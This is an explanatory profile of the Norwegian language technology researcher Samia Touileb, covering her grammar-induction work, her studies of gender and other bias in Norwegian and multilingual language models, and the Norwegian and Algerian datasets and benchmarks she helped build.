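# Samia Touileb: career and research in Norwegian language technology

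## Who is Samia Touileb, and how did her career develop?

Samia Touileb is an associate professor of natural language processing (NLP) in the Department of Information Science and Media Studies at the University of Bergen, Norway. She co-leads the language technology work at MediaFutures, a research centre at the university that develops media technology with Norwegian news companies. By 2026 she had also joined the university's new Centre for Norwegian Professional Language. On the university's *Samia Touileb* page, she lists her main interests as alignment (making an AI system act in line with intended goals and values), bias and fairness in NLP. Most of her publications since 2018 concern Norwegian, and a smaller number concern Arabic, especially Algerian.

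### The field and its terms

NLP, or language technology, is the field that builds and studies computer systems that handle human language. In the slides for a November 2023 talk, *Hva er KI i stand til å skape* ("What is AI able to create"), Touileb described the aim as getting computers to "understand" (her quotation marks) languages such as Norwegian.

The field's main tool is the pre-trained language model, which developers train on large amounts of text to predict words. They or others can then use the model directly or adapt it for other tasks. The models behind chatbots predict the next word, while masked language models, such as BERT, learn to fill in hidden words. Given "She works as a ___ at the hospital", a masked model returns a ranked list of likely words. Several of Touileb's studies of bias use this ranking to see which jobs or traits a model links with which people. Researchers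 compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks and scoring rules.

Norwegian has two official written standards, Bokmål and the less common Nynorsk. About 5 million people speak the language, according to the European Language Grid's *National Competence Centre Norway*. Norwegian has no official spoken standard, and people use their dialects in the public sector and on national television and radio.

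All this makes Norwegian difficult for NLP. Models need a lot of text, and 5 million people write far less of it than the world's English speakers do. Jon Atle Gulla, who directs the Norwegian research centre NorwAI, explained in *New Language Models in NorwAI* that the centre wanted to train its own models because earlier ones came from rather small data sets, and Norwegian applications lagged as a result. Testing is also difficult. A high score on an English benchmark is little guide to how well a model handles Nynorsk or a tweet in dialect, so somebody has to write or label Norwegian examples by hand, which Touileb has spent much of her career doing.

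### The Bergen doctorate and the blog project

Touileb's 2023 slides list a master's degree in artificial intelligence and a doctorate in information science. They give no university or year for the master's, and her university profiles omit it. The earliest dated record of her research is a 2012 talk, "Networks of texts and people", which the University of Bergen's Norwegian-language *Samia Touileb* page lists under the names of Touileb, Dag Elgesem and Lubos Steskal.

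The talk shares its title with a research project, NTAP, which ran from January 2012 to July 2015 with funding from the Research Council of Norway. NTAP developed tools to trace how knowledge and opinions spread through online social networks. According to the University of Bergen's *Samia Touileb* project page, Touileb was responsible for the language part. She was to find out how bloggers express statements and opinions, using methods that could easily be applied to other topics and languages. Other project members were to turn her data into visualisations for social scientists, media monitoring companies and ordinary readers.

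Her thesis followed in 2017. Touileb lists it in *Publications* as *Automatically Inducing Information Structures – A Text Mining Approach Based on the Distributional Hypothesis*. The university profiles list the degree as a PhD in NLP, while her slides list it as information science. The first probably refers to her subject and the second to her department, since her papers from those years are about NLP and carry the address of the Department of Information Science and Media Studies.

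### How grammar induction works

The "distributional hypothesis" in the thesis title goes back to the linguist Zellig Harris, who showed that one can discover the units of a language by comparing the surroundings in which words occur. Suppose a corpus, or collection of texts, contains the sentences "the nurse sold a boat", "the nurse sold a house", "the pilot sold a boat" and "the pilot sold a house". Lining them up reveals a frame with two slots, (the (nurse|pilot) sold a (boat|house)), where the bar means "or". Grammar induction finds such patterns automatically.

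Touileb worked with ADIOS, a grammar induction program that Zach Solan and colleagues published in 2005. The program doesn't need labelled text. It represents each sentence as a path through a network with one node per word, so sentences with common wording share parts of their paths. It picks the most significant pattern using a statistical criterion that favours frequent sequences in varied contexts. Next it looks for positions in the pattern that different words can fill, and groups those words into a class. It then adds the pattern and the class to the vocabulary as if they were single words and repeats the process, so patterns can contain other patterns.

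ADIOS is designed to produce a complete grammar of a corpus. In *Applying Grammar Induction to Text Mining* (2014), Andrew Salway, then at Uni Research Computing in Bergen, and Touileb used it more narrowly, to find what people typically write about a given subject, in a form richer than a list of keywords. They took about 1.4 million English-language posts from 3,000 blogs related to climate change and chose 17 key terms, including "carbon tax" and "sea levels". For each term, they extracted the clauses that contained it. They first gave ADIOS short snippets with only a few words around the term, then longer ones with up to 12 words on either side.

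After each run, they took the five most frequent patterns and dropped any with a slot that six or more items could fill, since such slots tend to be vague. They replaced every instance of the remaining patterns with a code, which made the wording around those patterns easier to detect in the next run.

One resulting pattern, from text near "global warming", was (to (confuse|mislead|educate) the public). Another grouped the words "dangers", "signs", "effect", "consequences" and "perils" before "of global warming". The word a blogger chooses can reveal an attitude, since one who writes about perils probably takes a different view from one who writes about effects. Salway and Touileb suggested that researchers could use such patterns to summarise a debate or to sort posts by opinion.

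They also tested whether their changes to ADIOS mattered. "Climate change" occurred in 48,241 clauses. A single ordinary run over the full clauses produced 698 patterns, more often with slots too broad to interpret. Adding the filtering and replacement steps, still on full clauses, cut this to eight. Using snippets gave between 86 and 198, depending on how fast they grew. The case for snippets rests on these counts and on the two researchers' own reading of the output. They had little idea how many patterns the method missed, and they called their conclusions tentative. The paper is good evidence that the technique can extract readable patterns from a huge, messy corpus, but much weaker evidence that those patterns fairly represent what the bloggers wrote.

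Touileb published two more papers with Salway in 2014. One, with Endre Tvinnereim as third author, presented the technique as a tool for data-driven text analysis, and the other proposed "constructions" as a unit for studying discourse. Salway and Touileb reported that a second corpus, with more restricted language than the blogs, yielded richer structures, as one would expect from a method that relies on repetition.

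### Topics and little-known names

The same phrase can have different connotations in different discussions, and a program that processes a dozen words at a time cannot take the whole discussion into account. In *ADIOS LDA*, Touileb and Steskal (2016) tried to solve this problem with topic modelling. They used latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary. LDA estimates both from the texts alone and assigns each occurrence of a word to its most likely topic.

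Touileb and Steskal collected roughly 100,000 English blog posts about surveillance from 2005 to 2014, a period that includes Edward Snowden's leak of documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA). They fitted 20 topics and attached a topic number to each word, so that "Snowden" in posts about the man became a different item from "Snowden" in posts about NSA data collection. Then they ran the modified ADIOS around the terms NSA, Snowden and PRISM (an NSA surveillance programme), which gave 879 patterns. In one pattern, PRISM was a "cyber espionage" programme in two topics and a "data monitoring" programme in another.

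They also proposed a score for whether a word keeps its sense from topic to topic. For each word, they noted which of its topic versions turned up together in the same slot. If a word has N different combinations of this kind, and version i belongs to nᵢ of them, then

pᵢ = (nᵢ − 1) / (N − 1),

and the word's score is the average of pᵢ over its versions. (A word with only one combination scores 1.) Take "president". Its versions from topics 2, 6 and 14 shared a slot, while the version from topic 16 appeared in another, so N is 2, every nᵢ is 1, and the score is zero. In the patterns themselves, the first group went with George W. Bush and the topic 16 version with Vladimir Putin.

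The example also shows a weakness, since "president" means much the same thing whether it refers to Bush or Putin. Touileb and Steskal checked by hand all the words that scored below 0.25. They judged about 44% ambiguous and 15% unambiguous, and could not decide on the remaining 40%. The score was therefore right for roughly three in four of the words they could classify, but the large number of undecided cases makes this a weak test. They described the results only as encouraging.

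In *Automatic identification of unknown names with specific roles*, Touileb, Pedersen and Sjøvaag (2018) put the link between form and meaning to a more practical use. One way to find out which politicians get into the news is to count names from a list, but existing lists favour people who are already visible nationally and tend to miss marginal and international figures. The researchers gave a program a list of known members of a group, and it searched a corpus of Norwegian news articles for further names that "naturally" belonged with them. A poster by the same three researchers that year makes clear that they had politicians in mind. The method assumes that the surface grammar of a sentence reflects part of its meaning, so the sentences around an obscure politician's name should resemble those around a famous one's. A person still has to check the names the program suggests.

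### Oslo and the main collaborators

By then Touileb had moved to Oslo as a postdoctoral researcher in the Language Technology Group (LTG), the NLP group at the University of Oslo's Department of Informatics. Her profiles give no dates for the post, but her teaching indicates roughly when she held it. Her University of Bergen profile lists a programming course in Bergen in spring 2017, then the Oslo bachelor's course in language technology every autumn from 2017 to 2020.

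The move shaped most of her later career, because in Oslo she met her most frequent co-authors. In May 2026 her page in the ACL Anthology, the field's open archive of papers, listed 15 entries shared with Lilja Øvrelid and 14 with Erik Velldal. The correct figure for Øvrelid is 16, since the archive lists one joint paper under the misspelling "Vrelid". Velldal led SANT, a University of Oslo project on sentiment analysis, the task of judging whether a text is positive or negative. The first paper the three published together, in 2018, presented a corpus of Norwegian reviews. They later wrote the studies of gender and occupation in language models that form the core of Touileb's work on bias.

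Touileb has three other frequent co-authors. Huiling You (seven shared entries) works with her on event extraction, which means identifying the events described in a text, including who took part, where and when. Jeremy Barnes (six) worked with her on sentiment analysis from 2019 and later on Norwegian dialects and Algerian. Petter Mæhlum (five) joined her for the dialect work in 2021 and later for several Norwegian datasets.

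### MediaFutures and the return to Bergen

Touileb returned to the University of Bergen around the start of 2021. Her profile links to a MediaFutures page whose address includes the date 20 January 2021 and describes her as a postdoc. An older University of Bergen page, *Samia Touileb*, lists publications up to 2022 and gives her title as researcher.

MediaFutures, in full the Research Centre for Responsible Media Technology and Innovation, belongs to a Research Council of Norway scheme for research centres that work with industry. A 2021 job notice, the University of Bergen's *Postdoctoral Research Fellow position in Natural Language Processing at MediaFutures*, sets out its purpose: to develop responsible technology in response to problems such as fake news, echo chambers and political polarisation. The centre divides its research into work packages, and Work Package 5 covers Norwegian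 language technology. In 2021 the notice named Koenraad De Smedt as a co-leader of the package. By 2024 Touileb held that role, as the University of Bergen's *Samia Touileb* page on its 2024 "Momentum" delegates confirms. (One university page, *Responsible Media Content Generation and Language Technology*, numbers the language package 3 instead of 5.)

Touileb's partners explain much of her later choice of subjects. When she advertised a doctoral position on generating news articles, with a deadline of 25 May 2024, she listed as partners the LTG in Oslo, the National Library of Norway, the media groups Schibsted and Amedia, and the broadcaster TV 2. News companies need to summarise articles and check claims, and they can supply text that a university would struggle to obtain alone.

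She signed that notice as associate professor, which is the earliest firm date for her present post, so she was appointed between 2022 and May 2024. She developed a new NLP course at Bergen, part of a university package on digital skills, and first taught it in autumn 2023. She has also taught a master's course on networks and text analysis and, in spring 2025, a basic introduction to AI.

Touileb also was one of nine editors of the Arabic NLP workshop's proceedings in 2021, and she joined larger editing teams in 2024 and 2025, after the workshop had become a conference. In 2023 she and Rustam Galimullin edited the proceedings of the Norwegian AI Society's symposium.

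Her newest affiliation is with the Centre for Norwegian Professional Language, or Fagspråksenteret. The Research Council funds the centre, and the university plans for it to run for eight years. According to the University of Bergen's *Centre for Norwegian Professional Language* page, the centre will study how professional language works and its role in society, with the goal of strengthening Norwegian as English gains ground. Touileb included the centre in her signature on a notice for a postdoctoral post there, with a closing date of 1 June 2026. The notice does not define her role at the centre. The postdoc will build language resources and models for NLP, and the work includes post-training, the further training that developers give a large language model after its initial training on text.

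## What did her studies of bias in language models find?

Touileb published seven papers on bias between 2020 and 2025. The models she tested linked women and men with different jobs and different insults, and small changes in the wording of a test could alter the result a lot. The work began in Oslo, with the corpus of Norwegian reviews she had helped Velldal and Øvrelid build.

### Book reviews by women and men

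The critics in that corpus rated books from 1 to 6. In *Gender and sentiment, critics and authors*, Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2020) recorded the gender of the critic and author for each of the corpus's 4,313 book reviews, first with lists of names and then by hand. They removed reviews by children, reviews of unknown authors and a few other groups, which left 4,083 reviews by 125 male and 74 female critics.

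Male critics devoted 74% of their reviews to male authors, compared with 48% for female critics. Female critics were also harder on female authors, giving 46% of their books a 5 or a 6, compared with between 52% and 54% for the other three pairings of critic and author gender. A gap of that size would rarely arise by chance if the reviews were independent of each other. But at most 74 critics wrote the 887 reviews in question, so a few strict critics could account for much of the gap.

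The researchers also trained a simple classifier to separate positive from negative reviews, and looked at the 200 words that most influenced its predictions. "Kill" and "kidnap" pointed to a negative review when the author was a woman and a positive one when the author was a man, which suggested to them that critics dislike crime novels by women. When men reviewed books by men, "romantic" and "sentimental" pointed to a negative review. These findings are weaker evidence than the ratings. As Touileb and colleagues acknowledged, the words may describe a book's characters instead of its author, and the researchers did not measure how large the differences were.

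In *Using Gender- and Polarity-Informed Models to Investigate Bias*, Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2021) tested whether a classifier judges reviews better when it also receives the gender of the people involved. They used 708 positive and 683 negative reviews and built the classifier on NorBERT, a Norwegian masked language model. They measured its performance with F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both false alarms and missed cases.

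With the text alone, the classifier scored 80.66 on the test reviews. Adding the author's gender raised this to 84.21, the critic's gender to 82.33, and both to 82.92. The test set had only 126 reviews, so the largest gain amounts to four or five reviews. On a second set of similar size, the three versions with gender information ranked in a different order, but all again scored higher than the text alone. Gender information therefore probably helped, but it is unclear which kind helped most.

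Touileb and her co-authors took the gain as confirmation that the ratings are skewed by gender. But the classifier improved most on positive reviews by women of books by women, which fits this explanation poorly. If it had only learned to expect low ratings for such reviews, it would have improved on the negative ones. The researchers also suggested, but did not test, that the same technique could reduce bias elsewhere. For example, a filter for toxic language might make fewer mistakes about members of a marginalised group who mention their own identity if it were given information about the writer.

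### How a bias probe works

A skewed set of reviews says little about the language model underneath the classifier. To examine the model itself, Touileb turned to bias probes, which are template sentences with a gap or a swapped word. Take the Norwegian sentence "___ er advokat" ("___ is a lawyer"). The researcher takes the probabilities that a masked model gives to *hun* ("she") and *han* ("he") and converts them into a percentage:

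women's share = P(she) / (P(she) + P(he)).

If the model gives "she" a probability of 0.06 and "he" 0.02, the women's share is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.02), or 75%. The researcher repeats this for hundreds of jobs.

The 75% means little without a baseline. Most earlier studies treated any departure from an even split between women and men as bias. In *Occupational Biases in Norwegian and Multilingual Language Models*, Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2022) instead compared the models with the actual shares of women and men in 418 Norwegian occupations. They argued that a model is not necessarily a problem if it reflects the fact that most Norwegian nurses are women, but that using this disparity to reject male applicants would be very harmful.

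They tested four Norwegian models and two multilingual ones. A model got a job right if it placed that job on the same side of 50% as the real workforce. The table gives the F1 scores for two of their five templates, here on a scale from 0 to 1, where a coin toss would score roughly 0.5.

| Model | "She/he is a ..." | "She/he works as a ..." |
|---|---|---|
| NorBERT | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| NorBERT2 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
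| NB-BERT | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| NB-BERT_Large | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| mBERT (multilingual) | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| XLM-RoBERTa (multilingual) | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The Norwegian models did better than the multilingual ones, especially on jobs where at least 75% of workers are of one gender. On the first template, NB-BERT had an F1 score of 0.92 for clearly female jobs. All six models did badly on jobs with a roughly even split, such as doctor and judge, and mostly treated them as male. The F1 scores exaggerate this failure, because a model that puts women at 49% in a job where the real figure is 51% is counted as wrong. But when the researchers compared the percentages directly for a few hand-picked balanced jobs, the models were still usually far off.

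### Small changes in wording

The two templates in the table mean nearly the same thing, yet NorBERT2's score fell from 0.73 to 0.54 between them while NB-BERT_Large's rose. The difference was even larger when the researchers replaced the pronouns with common Norwegian names and left the job blank. NorBERT scored 0.60 with "is a" and 0.35 with "works as a". With the template "the lawyer Oda", NorBERT ranked first among the six models on clearly male and female jobs. Touileb and colleagues suggested this was because NorBERT was trained on newspapers and Wikipedia, and journalists often introduce people by their occupation. That is plausible, but they did not test it by retraining a model on other text.

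Touileb followed this up alone in *Exploring the Effects of Negation and Grammatical Tense on Bias Probes* (2022), using 353 jobs and eight models, four Norwegian and four English. She noted which pronoun each model preferred for each job, then changed the tense of the sentence or added "not" and counted how many jobs switched from one pronoun to the other.

Changing "works as" to "worked as" switched the pronoun for 20% of the jobs in NorBERT and 34% in NorBERT2, almost always from "she" to "he". All eight models except NB-BERT_Large moved in that direction. The future tense moved three of the four Norwegian models towards "she", but most of the English ones towards "he". Touileb tentatively suggested that text about the past describes jobs as they were, while text about the future may mention women entering jobs that were once closed to them.

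She concluded that negation has little effect, which agreed with earlier evidence that masked models are largely insensitive to the word "not". Her tables support this for English but not for Norwegian, where negation mattered at least as much as tense. Fewer than 16% of jobs switched in 14 of the 16 English comparisons, but in only 7 of the 16 Norwegian ones. With NorBERT2, changing "works as" to "does not work as" switched 57.5% of jobs, all of them to "he". The paper's text gives the total number of comparisons under 16% as 24, but the tables show 21.

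Touileb recommended combining results from several tenses, and she did so in her next study of occupations.

### Comparing models with census figures

Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023), in *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data*, extended the comparison to ten models and to official figures from France, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used between 235 and 415 occupations per country. In place of two pronouns they used a list of up to 28 gendered words and phrases, such as "she", "the uncle" and "the sisters", and combined them with verbs in the past, present and future. For Norwegian alone this produced 69,720 sentences. They averaged the probabilities for each job and gave each model two scores:

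- The **descriptive score** is the percentage of jobs that the model places in the same category as the census. A job is female-dominated if women hold more than 55% of it, male-dominated if men do, and balanced if each gender has between 45% and 55%.
- The **normative score** is the percentage of jobs for which the model itself gives each gender between 45% and 55%, whatever the census figure is.

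On both, a higher score means closer agreement with the standard in question. Here is an example with four jobs and invented figures:

| Job | Women in census | Women's share in model | Matches census category? | Balanced in model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 90% | 80% | Yes | No |
| Pilot | 6% | 30% | Yes | No |
| Doctor | 52% | 48% | Yes | Yes |
| Plumber | 3% | 60% | No | No |

This model's descriptive score is 75% and its normative score is 25%. No model can score 100% on both unless every job in the country is balanced, so anyone using a model has to decide which score matters for their purpose.

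The real models had low normative scores, from 0% for the large version of the English model RoBERTa on British jobs to 18.55% for NB-BERT. Their descriptive scores were higher, from 34% to 49%, and Touileb and colleagues called most of them adequate.

RoBERTa's descriptive score on British jobs was 34.56%, all of it from female-dominated jobs. It classified no male-dominated or balanced jobs correctly. About 35% of the listed British jobs are female-dominated, so a model that labelled every job female would score about the same. On American jobs, the same pattern gave RoBERTa 42.81%, only six points below the best result in the study, 48.88% for the large English BERT. The two French models were right only about male-dominated jobs. The descriptive scores are hard to interpret because the paper does not report what a model would score by giving the same answer for every job.

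The results also seem inconsistent with those from the year before. With the template "she/he works as a", NB-BERT_Large had recognised male-dominated jobs very well, with an F1 of 0.87. In the 2023 study, the male-dominated jobs it placed correctly made up only 7% of all Norwegian jobs, and the female-dominated ones 34%, even though Norway has far more clearly male occupations than clearly female ones. The comparison is rough because the studies used different scoring. But the model was the same and the job lists were nearly the same, so the new set of gendered words and verbs is a likely cause. Averaging over many templates makes a result depend less on any one of them, but it doesn't show which templates are right.

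The descriptive score has since found a use outside the paper, in NorBench, a benchmark for Norwegian models that Touileb helped build.

### Hurtful and toxic completions

In *Measuring Harmful Representations in Scandinavian Language Models*, Touileb and Nozza (2022) examined whether language models from Denmark, Norway and Sweden match those countries' reputation for gender equality. They wrote 750 templates about women and men, such as "The women dream of being ___", and collected up to 20 of the most likely completions from each of nine models.

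Their first measure was HONEST, which Debora Nozza and two colleagues had introduced in 2021. It is the share of completions that appear in HurtLex, a list of offensive words sorted into categories. With 20 completions per template, the scores ran from 0.0012 for DanishRoBERTa to 0.0336 for DanishBERT, or about 3 hurtful completions in every 100. Low scores could be misleading, because DanishRoBERTa and one of the Swedish models mostly returned punctuation and other nonsense.

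Averaged over all categories, several models were about equally hurtful to both genders, but the kinds of insult differed. Words related to prostitution mostly followed mentions of women, and in DanishBERT they did so at more than twice the rate for men. General derogatory words were more common after mentions of men. Touileb and Nozza found that models trained only on cleaner text, from news and Wikipedia, were no less hurtful than those trained on text from the open web.

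The word list, HurtLex, is a weak point. Its Norwegian version is an automatic translation of a list made for Italian, and even a superficial check by the researchers found wrong and ambiguous entries. Some Scandinavian insults were missing. A word list also misses sentences that are offensive without containing an offensive word.

For that reason they also scored whole sentences with Perspective, an online service that rates how toxic a text is, and counted anything above 0.5 as toxic. By this measure, all nine models produced more toxic sentences about women than about men, although toxic sentences never exceeded 4% of a model's total. Toxic sentences about women made up 3.23% of DanishBERT's output and those about men 0.74%, a gap of 2.49 percentage points. The gap was 2.50 points for NB-BERT_Large and 1.57 for NorBERT.

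Perspective did not support Danish or Norwegian, so Touileb and Nozza machine-translated the sentences into English first. They checked this method with Swedish, which Perspective did support. For SwedishBERT, the original and the translation got the same label 96.84% of the time. Of the 104 sentences where the labels differed, only five had serious translation errors. Most of the others were translated correctly, and their labels differed apparently because Perspective was less likely to label text toxic in Swedish. For example, "The women worked as slaves" was labelled toxic only in English. Translation errors are therefore unlikely to explain the gap. The check doesn't rule out that Perspective is more likely to label sentences toxic when they are about women, which would inflate the gap for all nine models.

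### Criticism of template probes

Other researchers have also criticised probes of this kind. In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) pointed out that templates often state explicitly which group a person belongs to, while writers tend to leave out what readers will assume. They may write "a male nurse", but seldom "a female nurse". A template that spells out both is partly testing the model on a phrase that is rare in its training data, so an odd result may come from the phrase rather than from bias towards the group.

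This affects Touileb's occupation probes less than most, because "she" and "he" are both common and a writer normally has to choose one. She also partly answered the more general complaint that templates are fragile, by measuring the fragility herself and then widening her set of templates. But the 2023 templates all had the same basic form, a person followed by a verb and a job, which she and her co-authors listed as a limitation.

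The probe studies also did not test whether bias inside a model carries over to the tasks people use it for, such as sorting job applications. Only the two studies of book reviews measured how gender affects a working classifier. In the 2020 study, classifiers trained on reviews of books by one gender were about as accurate on reviews of books by the other. In the 2021 study, adding gender information improved the scores.

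### Age, disability and nationality

The results so far concern models from about 2019 to 2023, most of which were built to fill in missing text. They do not cover today's chat models, which are much larger and are trained further in how to respond. The smaller version of the original BERT has about 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while *NorwAI's Large Language Models* (2026) describes Norwegian models with up to 45 billion.

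In the most recent of the seven papers, *Ableism, Ageism, Gender, and Nationality bias in Norwegian and Multilingual Language Models*, Sjåvik and Touileb (2025) tested two masked models and four that generate text, which were GPT-4, Llama 3 and the Norwegian models NorMistral and NorwAI-Llama2. They adapted an English data set, which they translated with GPT-4 and corrected by hand, and wrote their own sentences about disability, for a total of 5,875 test items.

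Each item was a sentence with a gap and three options. Some sentences mentioned a group, such as 65-year-olds or people from South Sudan, and the model chose a positive, negative or neutral trait. Others contained a trait, such as "friendly", and the model chose the group. The traits had no real connection to the groups, so an unbiased model should choose a good trait equally often for a 30-year-old and a 65-year-old.

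When the trait was negative instead of positive, GPT-4 chose the older group 30 percentage points more often, the poorer country 23 points more often and the person with a disability 17 points more often. Sjåvik and Touileb summarised such patterns with Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the answer does not depend on the prompt. GPT-4 had the highest value, 0.289, when it chose a group to fit a trait, but only 0.069 when it chose a trait to fit a group. Llama 3 scored 0.200 in both directions. Nine of the twelve results were statistically significant, though with thousands of items even a very weak correlation can be significant.

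The two Norwegian text generators had lower values, between 0.007 and 0.086, but that doesn't necessarily mean they are fairer. Both often ignored the instructions and gave long answers, which the researchers had to search for one of the three options. A model that picks options more or less at random would also score close to zero. The disability items have the problem that Kohankhaki and colleagues raised, which is that people rarely mention that someone does *not* have a disability.

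Gender had much less effect in this study. The highest correlation was 0.061, for GPT-4, and most models showed no significant link. One of these was NB-BERT_Large, which had linked jobs to gender in 2022 and had the widest toxicity gap of the nine Scandinavian models. Sjåvik and Touileb gave the same model a different task. The earlier studies asked about occupations or let it complete the sentence freely, while theirs offered it a choice of general traits. A model can treat women and men alike when choosing between "friendly" and "unfriendly" and still associate plumbers with men.

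## What has she helped build for Norwegian, Algerian and the newsroom?

The first large resource Touileb helped build was the Norwegian Review Corpus (NoReC), which supplied the book reviews for her first bias studies. Since then she has co-written papers presenting datasets of dialect tweets, Algerian comments, news events and summaries, and models trained on them.

### Reviews with ready-made labels

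A sentiment classifier learns from texts already marked as positive or negative, and marking thousands of them by hand is expensive. Norwegian critics had in effect done this already by rating everything from theatre to children's clothing with the face of a die, a practice that the newspaper VG probably started with film reviews in 1952. *NoReC* (Velldal, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2017) used these ratings as labels. The researchers extracted 35,194 reviews from eight news sources, using articles supplied by the media groups Schibsted and Aller Media and the public broadcaster NRK. They set aside the newest 10% in each category for testing, partly so that reviews of the same product would not appear in both the training and test data.

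The corpus is less varied than its size suggests. Reviews of film, television and music make up 72% of it, and only 533 reviews are in Nynorsk, too few for a serious test on that written standard. Touileb is fifth of six authors, and the paper does not list individual contributions. It raised possible gender bias in the ratings as a question for later work, and she took up that question in 2020.

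A second release has more than 43,000 reviews. Øvrelid and others labelled 412 of them in finer detail, marking who expresses an opinion and how strongly. *Entity-Level Sentiment* (2024) then added labels for the overall sentiment towards each of 2,479 entities in those texts.

### Dialect in tweets

Many Norwegians tweet in dialect, whereas newspaper reviews follow the written standards. For *NorDial*, Barnes, Mæhlum and Touileb (2021) collected 1,073 tweets by searching for short phrases typical of Bokmål, Nynorsk or a dialect, such as "æ har" for "I have" (*jeg har* in Bokmål). Two native speakers labelled the tweets as Bokmål, Nynorsk, dialect or mixed. On the 126 tweets that both labelled, their agreement was 0.76, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The three authors state that they contributed equally.

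The best classifier, built on NB-BERT, had an F1 of 0.79 on the test tweets, compared with 0.69 for a simpler method. Its F1 for recognising dialect alone was 0.86. These figures are rough because there were only 110 test tweets. The researchers also found that traits from Trøndelag, in central Norway, were especially common, and suggested that people there write in dialect more readily because it differs so much from both written standards. The search phrases used to collect the tweets could also explain this pattern, since they determined which tweets entered the corpus.

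The corpus has since grown to 6,670 tweets with later annotations from the project's repository, according to *HiTZ at VarDial 2025 NorSID* (2024). In *Annotating Norwegian Language Varieties on Twitter for Part-of-Speech* (2022), Mæhlum, Kåsen, Touileb and colleagues used 104 of the original test tweets to check how well programs identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, in informal writing. Existing dialect data consisted of transcribed speech with consistent spelling, whereas people on Twitter spell as they like.

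For *Identifying Token-Level Dialectal Features in Social Media* (Barnes, Touileb and colleagues, 2023), three linguistics students marked individual words in 2,455 dialect tweets with 21 dialect features. These marks show what makes a tweet dialectal, which a single label for the whole tweet doesn't. In "Æ e her for å vinn" ("I am here to win"), for example, *æ* is a dialect pronoun, *e* is a dialect form of "am", and *vinn* has lost the final *-e* of *vinne*. The annotation cost 7,000 euros. Simple rules that a linguist on the team wrote scored 16.4 out of 100 on average, and NB-BERT scored 58.4. NB-BERT's results varied widely by feature. It scored 94.7 on forms of "to be" but only 5.7 on local vocabulary, and it found none of the few examples of unusual grammatical gender.

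All three students came from eastern Norway, and they noticed that the Trøndelag dialect was again overrepresented. The paper argues that the work matters because a program that fails on dialect gives its users worse service or forces them to write in a standard form. A tool with this error pattern would help some dialect users much more than others.

### A common test for Norwegian models

By 2023 there were several Norwegian language models, but researchers tested them on separate datasets with no common procedure. *NorBench* (Samuel, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2023) brought existing datasets together and set common scoring rules. The tasks include finding names, judging sentiment (with data from NoReC), spotting ungrammatical sentences, answering questions about a text and translating Bokmål into Nynorsk. The team also trained two new families of models, NorBERT3 and NorT5, on about 25 billion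 words. The table gives some of the scores, out of 100.

| Model | Parameters | Parts of speech | Sentiment of reviews | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (English only) | 111 million | 97.9 | 57.3 | 44.9 |
| mBERT (multilingual) | 178 million | 98.4 | 67.9 | 76.5 |
| NorBERT | 111 million | 98.8 | 70.1 | 72.5 |
| NorBERT3, small | 40 million | 98.9 | 74.4 | 80.5 |
| NB-BERT_Large | 355 million | 98.7 | 79.2 | 87.0 |
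| NorBERT3, large | 353 million | 99.1 | 79.2 | 88.7 |

Even a model built for English can learn to label Norwegian parts of speech almost perfectly, so that task no longer separates good models from bad ones. Question answering still separates them, and the best model came close to the human score of 91.1. The small NorBERT3 beat the original NorBERT on all three tasks with about a third of the parameters, which is useful for anyone without much computing power.

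The team expected repeating the cleaner texts during training to help, but the results were slightly worse overall. Training on newspaper text alone improved sentiment analysis, perhaps because the reviews also come from newspapers.

Touileb is the third of eight authors, and the bias tests follow her earlier papers. On the hurtful-word measure, the large NorBERT3 scored 0.0033 and the original NorBERT 0.0258, so the new model produced about an eighth as many listed hurtful words. On the occupation test, the multilingual mBERT scored best for gender balance even though it mostly linked jobs with men, and Samuel and colleagues suspected a weakness in the score itself.

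### Algerian and its scripts

Touileb has also worked on Algerian, a spoken variety of Arabic with no official spelling. It mixes in French, Berber and Modern Standard Arabic, often within a sentence. People write it online in Arabic letters, Latin letters or both. In Latin script, they use digits for Arabic sounds that have no Latin letter, as in *9alli* ("he said") and *we3lach* ("why").

If a language model is trained on Standard Arabic or French, its training data includes only some of the words used in informal Algerian. The model may also treat different spellings of a word as unrelated, and even the name "Algeria" has at least five spellings in Arabic letters. Models split unfamiliar words into fragments, which often have no meaning of their own. *Does Manipulating Tokenization Aid Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2023) cites Touileb's work with Barnes as evidence that this splitting happens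 much more often with informal Algerian than with standard languages.

For *Identifying Sentiments in Algerian Code-switched User-generated Comments* (2020), Adouane, Touileb and Bernardy built what was then, to their knowledge, the largest Algerian corpus of its kind. They gathered 50,000 comments from 139 popular YouTube channels and kept 36,120, dropping those in other Arabic varieties or entirely in Latin letters. Two native speakers labelled each comment as positive, negative, neutral or mixed. The mixed class was the largest, with 11,736 comments, because people often praised a video and attacked other commenters in the same comment.

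Adouane and colleagues tried four classifiers. The most accurate, at 66.8%, was nearly useless on negative comments, with an F1 of 2.5 out of 100. A network that reads words letter by letter was slightly less accurate but performed more evenly, with an F1 of 39.1 on negative comments. The researchers suggested that reading letters makes it less sensitive to odd spellings. Adding lists of positive and negative words raised its F1 on negative comments by 10.5 points. That figure is probably inflated, because they compiled the lists from the entire labelled corpus, including the comments they later used for testing.

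The next dataset separated the effect of script from that of language. An earlier study had found that a model learned to process Latin-script Algerian better from Maltese than from Standard Arabic. Maltese is related to Arabic but uses Latin letters, so either the relationship or the alphabet could have helped. For *The interplay between language similarity and script*, Touileb and Barnes (2021) took roughly 1,300 Latin-script sentences from a corpus of forum comments and song lyrics that other researchers had annotated for grammar. Native speakers rewrote each sentence twice, once in Arabic letters and once using both scripts, according to the origin of each word. In the mixed version of "ycombati la misere" ("he fights misery"), "la misère" stays in Latin letters, but *ycombati* is written in Arabic letters because speakers have given the French verb an Arabic form.

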